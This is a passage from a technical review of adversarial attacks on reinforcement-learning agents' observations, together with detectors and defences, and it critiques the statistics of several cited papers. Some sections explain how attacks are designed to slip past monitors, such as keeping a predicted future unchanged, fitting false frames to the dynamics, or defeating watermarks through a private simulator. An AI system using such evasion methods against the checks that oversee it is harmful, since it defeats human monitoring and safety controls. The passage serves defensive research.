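| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 0.80 | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 0.84 | 0.990 |

Sun and colleagues take the table as support for the trilemma because no attack scores best on every measure. But SHIFT-O, which should fit the history poorly, has a distance of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it is hard to distinguish from the attacks with values near 0.8. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that SHIFT-O nearly achieves all three goals, but it is more likely that the distance barely changes when a car vanishes from a small part of the screen.

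### How well the false frames were hidden

The appendix on detection uses the same distance for two automatic alarms. One detects three successive steps with unusually large changes, and the other adds up small deviations over time. Both missed SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I in Freeway but caught every noise attack with a budget of 15/255. They also missed a one-degree rotation of the image, so their failure to detect SHIFT is weak evidence that it respects the dynamics. The appendix reports each attack only as "detected" or "undetected", without rates of detection or false alarms.

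SHIFT also did well on realism, which Sun and colleagues measured with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This network was trained only on clean frames, so it reconstructs strange ones badly. Its reconstruction error was about 1.0 for SHIFT's frames and about 3.5 for those of PGD at 1/255. But SHIFT uses the same kind of autoencoder, trained for the attack, to correct its frames while generating them. The low error shows that this correction worked. Testing the frames with a detector that the attack hadn't optimised against would give better evidence of realism.

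One detector had a different basis: DIRE, a method for recognising images from diffusion models. DIRE adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and examines the difference between the result and the original. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on these differences using clean frames and ordinary generated ones. It flagged 95 to 98% of ordinary generated frames but only 3 to 5% of SHIFT's. They suspect that steering the content makes the differences look like those of real images. The classifier was not trained on SHIFT frames and might perform much better if it were. None of these detectors compares a new frame with one predicted from the previous frame and action.

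SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame, ten times as long as PGD. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, although it allows only about five frames per second on their hardware. An earlier type of diffusion model did similar damage but needed 5 seconds per frame.

### Agents with learned world models

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how their environment will change. DreamerV3, for example, keeps an internal state that summarises its past observations, updates that state with every frame and uses it to choose actions. Such an agent has the memory that SA-DQN lacked in the SHIFT tests, and it could in principle detect a frame that doesn't follow from the previous one. Three papers from 2026 report attacks on agents of this type. All three used norm-bounded attacks, and their main experiments were on agents without added defences.

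*CIVA* tested six attacks on DreamerV3 with a budget of 24/255. Its own attack reuses a small set of noise patterns that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, and changes them slowly. This attack reduced the return from 952 to 704 in Walker and from 21 to 3 in Pong. It began at step 200 of 1,000, so the Walker agent lost roughly a third of what it would have earned from then on.

The attack labelled "Illusory" did less harm, leaving the agent with scores of 795 in Walker and 16 in Pong. These scores are weak evidence of how well the attack of Franzmeyer and colleagues works, because the norm-bounded version in *CIVA* calculates each frame's noise separately instead of learning over whole episodes. In Walker, that noise changed by an average of 11 brightness levels per pixel from one frame to the next, compared with 0.6 for the paper's own attack.

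The Pong results also need confirmation. *CIVA* describes them as averages over five episodes, but all six returns under attack are whole numbers. If the episode scores varied freely, the chance of getting six whole-number averages would be about 1 in 16,000, so some of the figures may come from a single episode.

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for strong attacks. A language model proposes settings such as the type of attack and the budget, starting from those that worked on similar tasks and adjusting them after each trial. The search covered 46 tasks with DreamerV3 and smaller sets of tasks with three other agents. On Atari games, the attacks it found reduced the return by an average of 103% of the clean return, compared with 45% for random search.

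One game, PrivateEye, inflates that average. Its loss was more than seven times the clean return, which is possible because scores can become negative. Without PrivateEye, the averages are 79% for the new method and 41% for random search. This still large difference matters for testing defences, because a defence can appear robust if the attacker has searched badly.

The Freeway results again show why clean returns matter. Guo and colleagues report a loss of exactly zero for every search method, although their best attack changed the agent's preferred action in 52% of the steps they checked. The simplest explanation is that the agent never scored even without an attack, so an attack could not lower its return.

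In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked three robot controllers trained both to choose actions and to predict future camera images. They changed each pixel by at most about 8 brightness levels and tested the controllers in two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboTwin. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each controller completed.

| Controller | LIBERO, no attack | LIBERO, attacked | RoboTwin, no attack | RoboTwin, attacked |
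|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only actions | 96.5 | 43.1 | 92.1 | 84.4 |
| Predicts images and actions together | 98.1 | 61.5 | 93.3 | 86.0 |
| Predicts the future, then acts | 98.4 | 66.1 | 92.9 | 75.4 |

In LIBERO, random noise of the same size as the attack reduced the success of the two controllers that predict the future to 71.0% and 75.2%. These drops were nearly three quarters as large as those the attack caused. The controllers therefore seem fragile in general, although Li and colleagues describe random noise as much weaker than their attack.

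A second version of the attack is designed to keep the controller's predicted future close to the one it would produce without an attack, so that a monitor checking only the prediction wouldn't detect it. This version was almost as harmful, leaving success rates of 63.0% and 67.0% in LIBERO. In a matched comparison, though, it reduced the shift in the predicted future by only 7%, from 14.0 to 13.0, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether a monitor would detect that shift. Their attack also isn't designed to keep successive camera images consistent with the robot's movements. The results are therefore evidence that a world model doesn't automatically protect an agent against noise, but they don't show how such an agent would cope with an imaginary sequence like SHIFT-I's.

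## Detection and protected sensors

If no policy can withstand an attack, the victim can still try to detect the attack and stop, or rely on a sensor that the attacker can't alter. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) study attacks that change the victim's actions, and bound how much these attacks can reduce its return. The bound depends on the environment and not on the victim's policy, so they suspect that a robust policy may not always exist and that detecting the attack may then be the better defence.

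Detecting an attack helps only if the victim can then do something safe. A robot arm can brake, but a CartPole agent can't stop safely, because the pole falls unless the agent keeps balancing it.

### Checking each observation against a prediction

The detector that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained on clean episodes uses a neural network to predict each observation from the previous observation and action. It builds on CUSUM, a standard method for finding the moment when a stream of data changes. At each step, CUSUM calculates

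*z*ₜ = log [*p*_attack(*o*ₜ | *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) / *p*(*o*ₜ | *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)],

which is positive if the observation is more likely under attack than without one. It adds this to a running total that can't fall below zero,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Weak evidence of an attack can therefore build up over many steps.

The 2023 version of the detector doesn't have this build-up. The four control tasks are deterministic, so an observation is either possible or impossible given the previous one. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore set *z*ₜ to zero if the prediction error is within a tolerance and to infinity if it isn't. They chose the tolerance so that the alarm went off in 3% of clean episodes.

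In the 2024 ICLR version, at B = 0.2 and the same false-alarm rate, the detector flagged 95.6% to 100% of episodes under the SA-MDP attack, depending on the task, but only 0% to 3.7% under the illusory attack.

The 2023 version also adjusts the adversary scores for detection by giving the attacker zero for any episode the detector flags. The SA-MDP attack's average score then drops from 87 to nearly zero, while the illusory attack's score of 67 hardly changes. But this adjustment counts an alarm as a complete success for the defender even if it comes after the damage. An undefended CartPole agent under attack lasts about nine steps, or less than a fifth of a second, so the alarm would have to be very quick.

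Short episodes also complicate the comparison with the 3% false-alarm rate. If each step carries the same risk, a detector that raises a false alarm in 3% of 500-step episodes would raise one in about 0.06% of ten-step episodes. A detection rate of 3% on ten-step episodes would then be about fifty times the false-alarm rate for clean episodes of that length.

A more serious objection is that the researchers matched the illusory attack's limit on inconsistency to the detector's sensitivity. This partly explains the low detection rates, since the SA-MDP attack was not designed to avoid the detector. A better detector might catch the illusory attack. CartPole's equations are public, so a victim could run the simulator and detect far smaller deviations than a learned model can.

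A capable attacker would tune its attack to any detector it knew about, but a more sensitive detector can still force it to do less damage. If a CartPole victim checked its observations against the exact simulator, the attacker could use only exact illusions, which are false observations that fit the environment's dynamics perfectly. The mirrored episode is one such illusion, and under it the pole falls after about 30 steps instead of nine.

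### Who knows the environment better

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this contest for a victim that has learned a Q-function but no model of the dynamics. After each step, the victim calculates

*d* = Q(*s*, *a*) − *r* − γV(*s′*),

where V(*s′*) is the highest Q-value in the next state it observes. It averages *d* separately for each pair of state and action. If the Q-function is accurate and nobody is attacking, each average should be near zero. The alarm goes off if any of them exceeds (1 + γ)η in size, where η is an upper limit on the error in the Q-function.

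The attacker in this model has learned the transition rule by watching, and it generates false states from its imperfect copy. Let Φ be the smallest amount, over all pairs of state and action, by which the attacker's mistakes change the expected reward plus discounted future value. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the method can guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough data, exactly when

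Φ > 2(1 + γ)η.

The condition holds only if the victim's model of the environment is more accurate than the attacker's. If the attacker's model is exact, Φ is zero and the condition can't hold.

They also prove that the victim's required learning time grows in proportion to the attacker's, with a scaling factor of (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. Their simulation of a random walk over eleven positions confirmed the proportional growth, but it used γ = 0.4, which gives a factor of about 9. At γ = 0.99, which is more typical in deep reinforcement learning, the factor is about 4 million.

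In the tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the attacker had the advantage because it had access to the true transition rule, while the detector's network had two hidden layers of only ten units each.

### What people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate-level students to watch short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. The participants first watched a clean example of each task, then judged whether the system in each later video was the same. The table gives the percentage of videos they marked as false.

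| Video | Both tasks | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Illusory attack | 32.4 | 37.0 | 27.7 |
| SA-MDP attack | 81.4 | 96.3 | 66.7 |
| MNP attack | – | – | 83.3 |

The study shows that people can notice norm-bounded attacks at B = 0.2, at least in these two tasks, but it is too small to show that they can't notice illusory ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between illusory and clean videos, with about 108 judgements of each. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 14 percentage points fewer "false" verdicts for illusory videos to 11 points more. Judgements by the same person are probably related, which would widen the interval further.

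The percentages also fit nine participants better than ten. Each person judged six videos of each kind per task, and 96.3% matches 52 out of 54 judgements but no whole number out of 60. Every published standard deviation is about a third of its percentage, which is unusual for such errors.

The task was hard for the participants, who also rejected a third of the clean videos. Each CartPole clip lasted only ten frames, or a fifth of a second of simulated time. An operator who knows the machine and watches it for an hour might do much better.

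### Surprise in a learned world model

A world model can serve as a detector without extra training because it already predicts what should come next. LeWorldModel converts each camera image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts the list for the next image. The squared difference between the predicted and actual lists, called surprise, should rise when something impossible happens.

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They altered the camera images so that the model registered the block about 17 pixels from its true position. Changes of at most 4/255 per pixel cut the success rate from 87% to 35%, while random noise twice as large did not lower it.

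They then measured surprise on 498 clips, with the alarm set to go off in 5% of clean clips. The alarm detected every clip that contained a single false frame, because the block seemed to jump. When every frame showed the same displacement, it detected only 44%, 57% and 59% of clips at pixel budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Bhosikar and colleagues give the overall range as 42% to 59%.

This attack is both norm-bounded and roughly consistent with the dynamics. A person looking at the altered image would still see the block in its true place, but the model's internal record follows a plausible false sequence. The sequence is slightly wrong because the agent touches the block in one place while the model registers the block in another. The block seems to move without contact, which may account for some of the detections. The attacker also didn't try to keep surprise low. An attacker that did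 would probably trigger fewer alarms, and with an exact private copy of the environment it would trigger no more than clean clips do.

Watching for longer would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. If clips were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in five clips would be about 99% under a 4/255 attack and 23% without one.

LeWorldModel also receives an image of the goal, and its planner chooses actions that should lead there. Altering only this image by up to 4/255 lowered the success rate to 32%. Surprise can't detect the change, because the model never predicts the goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera frame, but don't test this or any other new defence.

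### Longer patterns need more data

A victim can also test whether older observations help predict the next one, which they shouldn't in a Markov environment. Such a test could expose a recording that repeats, or an attacker whose small errors are all in the same direction.

Franzmeyer and colleagues include this test in their list of what an ideal detector should check, but warn that it can require a great many samples. The number depends on how strong the pattern is. To find a correlation of size *r* between prediction errors a known number of steps apart, with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, a standard approximation gives about 7.9/*r*² steps. A victim that doesn't know the distance in advance and tries 100 of them needs more than twice as many:

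| Correlation | Steps needed, known distance | Steps needed, any of 100 distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 470 |
| 0.1 | 790 | 1,900 |
| 0.03 | 8,700 | 21,000 |

Errors that all point the same way are also hard to detect. Suppose an attacker adds 0.001 units of movement per step, and the victim's model makes random errors of about 0.01. Adding up the errors would reveal the attack after roughly 620 steps, which is longer than a full CartPole episode. An attacked episode may last only ten steps, so the victim would have to combine evidence from about sixty failed episodes.

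The victim cannot feasibly test for every possible pattern, even in a small environment. A grid with 25 cells and four actions has 100 cell-action pairs, so there are a million possible three-step histories, and the victim would have to observe each one many times.

### Detectability against damage

Russo and Proutiere measure how quickly the best possible detector could find an attack on the victim's actions. Let I be the average KL divergence per step between the next-state distribution under attack and the one without it. If the victim wants false alarms to be at least T steps apart on average, the expected delay before it detects an attack is at least about

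ln T / I,

when T is large. CUSUM achieves this limit if the victim knows both distributions. With T equal to a million steps, an attack with I = 0.1 would take about 140 steps to detect, and one with I = 0.01 about 1,400.

Unlike the KL measure in the definition of illusory attacks, the measure *I* averages over what happens under attack, so a single impossible transition makes *I* infinite.

Russo and Proutiere then look for attacks that do the most damage for a given I. In a simulated warehouse ordering stock for uncertain demand, they compared their attack with one limited only by how far it could change each order. Both did similar damage, but the best detector took about three times as long to detect theirs. Their attack randomized its changes, which made them harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in demand. A related calculation finds the least detectable attack that causes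 a given loss. An operator could use this to choose a policy under which harmful attacks are easy to detect.

In Russo and Proutiere's model of attacks on actions, the reward depends on the true state, which the victim observes, and on the action the victim chose. An attack that leaves the statistics of both unchanged therefore also leaves the average reward unchanged, so a harmful attack always leaves some evidence. This guarantee doesn't hold for a perfect illusion, because the victim no longer observes the true state. Russo and Proutiere analyse only attacks on actions and leave attacks on observations to future work.

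### Random test signals in the actions

All the detectors described so far are passive, so they catch an attacker only when the attacker makes a mistake. Control engineers also use an active method called watermarking, in which the controller adds a small secret random signal to its actions and checks whether the sensor readings show the effect. It works well against replayed recordings, which can't contain the response to a signal the controller has only just generated.

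A system with one state variable shows the principle. Let

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *αx*ₜ + *β*(*u*ₜ + *e*ₜ) + *w*ₜ,

where *u*ₜ is the intended action, *e*ₜ the secret signal and *w*ₜ the natural noise. The controller subtracts *αx*ₜ + *βu*ₜ from the next reading. With an honest sensor, *βe*ₜ + *w*ₜ remains, and this correlates with *e*ₜ. With an old recording, the correlation vanishes. If the signal's effect is a tenth as large as the natural noise, the correlation is about 0.1, so the check takes around 790 steps. A stronger signal gives a faster answer but disturbs the task more.

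*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that a false sensor with no access to the secret signal can add essentially no distortion, on average over time, without being detected. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) develops tests that work with a limited number of samples, so that the controller can switch to other sensors.

Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, apply the idea to a learned controller that works from images. Their simulated robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaces the camera feed with a recording that starts from a matching situation, so the picture doesn't jump. A neural network predicts how the action, including the secret signal, should change a compressed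 version of the image, and the detector accumulates the differences between prediction and observation.

| Result over 30 episodes | No watermark | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the recording, without an earlier false alarm | 0 | 29 |
| False alarms in clean episodes | 0 | 6 |

The median delay was 1.23 seconds, or about 37 steps. The improvement is large, but a false alarm in a fifth of clean episodes would be a nuisance in a factory. The comparison also uses the same alarm threshold with and without the watermark. A lower threshold without the watermark would have raised some false alarms, but might also have detected some attacks.

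When the alarm persists, a simple backup controller stops the arm. In a separate test under attack, the arm came within 3 centimetres of the person in 20 of 30 episodes without the backup and in none with it.

This success doesn't carry over to every dynamics-consistent attack. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't observe the secret signal, but an attacker who feeds the action actually sent to the robot into a private simulator would reproduce the signal's effect. In CartPole, the attacker reads the true state and, because there is no natural noise, can work out the exact push from the cart's motion without intercepting the action.

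Natural noise hides the signal but may not stop the attack. In the one-variable system, the attacker can report *x*ₜ + *δ*ₜ, with *δ*ₜ₊₁ = *αδ*ₜ. These false readings obey the dynamics exactly and respond correctly to both *u*ₜ and *e*ₜ. The attacker needs only the live reading and *α*. The attack achieves little if *α* is between −1 and 1, because the error fades by itself, but if *α* is larger than 1, the error grows until the readings are worthless.

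This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Dynamic Watermarking*, which limits what the sensor adds at each step but not how the dynamics change an initial error. A balanced pole is unstable, so it is a dangerous case, and the mirrored CartPole episode is nearly an attack of this kind. A watermark therefore protects best where an attacker has only recordings, or where old errors die out on their own.

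### A sensor that the attacker can't alter

The backup controller in the robot test relied on a protected channel, the arm's own measurements of its position and speed. These were enough to stop the arm but not to keep it away from the person, because they contain no information about where the person is. The main controller received the same measurements throughout and still followed the false images.

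Franzmeyer and colleagues tested protected channels in CartPole by letting the attacker alter either the cart's readings or the pole's, but not both. They compared an ordinary victim with one that had trained against an illusory attacker with the same restriction.

| Protected readings | Ordinary victim | Victim trained under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pole's angle and angular velocity | 9.8 | 182.4 |
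| Cart's position and velocity | 8.8 | 15.5 |

True readings of the pole did not help the ordinary victim. Its policy combined all four readings, so the attacker could still control the victim's pushes by altering the other two. The victim learned to give the true readings more weight only through training.

A simpler defence is to train a policy on the protected readings alone. The attacker can't influence this policy, so its return is the same with or without an attack. The blind-policy bound extends to this case. If an attacker with no budget limit makes the other readings uninformative, no policy can guarantee a higher return than the best policy that uses only the protected readings. Franzmeyer and colleagues don't report such a policy for CartPole. If it had memory, it could estimate the cart's position from its own pushes. Uncertainty about the starting state would put this estimate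 off by only about half a unit over a full episode, and the track allows 2.4 units on either side.

The cart's readings look much less useful, but they do contain information about the pole, because a leaning pole pulls slightly on the cart. According to the simulator's equations, a lean of 3 degrees changes the cart's velocity by about 0.00075 units per step, while a push changes it by about 0.2. In a simulator without noise, a victim could recover the angle by comparing successive velocities. On a real machine, sensor noise would probably hide the pole's effect. A policy without memory can't make the comparison, which may partly explain why the trained victim lasted only 15.5 steps, while the best fixed plan lasted roughly 40.

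How much a channel reveals depends on the dynamics, the noise and the victim's memory. In control theory, a state is observable if the readings over time, together with the actions, determine it.

A protected channel also helps with detection, because false readings have to fit the true ones. If the cart's readings are protected, false pole readings have to be consistent with the cart's slight changes in speed. Protecting the pole's readings instead helps less, because neither the cart's position nor a constant cart speed affects the pole. An attacker could add a steadily growing error to the cart's position without contradicting the pole's true readings.

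### When nobody knows which sensors are false

To use a protected channel, the victim must know in advance which sensor to trust. Secure state estimation is the problem of recovering the true state when an attacker controls some sensors and the victim doesn't know which. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) distinguishes this from detection, which only has to establish which sensors are under attack.

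If a car has three speedometers and an attacker controls at most one, the two that agree must be right. If it has only two, a disagreement shows that one is false but not which one. In general, if an attacker controls up to *q* sensors and two possible states would produce different readings on at most 2*q* sensors, the attacker can make those states impossible to tell apart by falsifying half of the differing readings to match one state and leaving the other half to match the other. The victim can therefore recover the state only if any two possible states would produce different readings over time on more than 2*q* sensors.

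CartPole's four readings show what this means in practice. For small angles and without noise:

- Two different pole angles eventually affect all four readings, because the pole also pulls on the cart. The victim can therefore recover the pole's state if any one reading is false.
- Two different cart speeds affect only the readings of speed and position. If one of these is false, the victim can notice the conflict but can't resolve it.
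- Two different cart positions affect only the position reading, so a constant error there is undetectable.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study this problem for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. They give an efficient estimation algorithm based on error-correcting codes, which repair corrupted messages. They also show that designing a resilient controller reduces to designing a resilient estimator. For such systems, a designer can therefore keep an existing controller and give it a better estimate instead of training it under attack.

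Finding the false sensors can be slow. If five of a victim's 20 sensors are false, there are 15,504 possible sets of five to consider. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* uses a solver that combines logical reasoning with numerical checks to search for the right set.

None of this helps against an attacker who can alter every reading, which is what most tests of observation attacks assume. Adding sensors helps only if the attacker can't reach them all in the same way. For example, a camera with 7,056 pixels counts as a single sensor if the attacker controls the cable connecting it to the policy.
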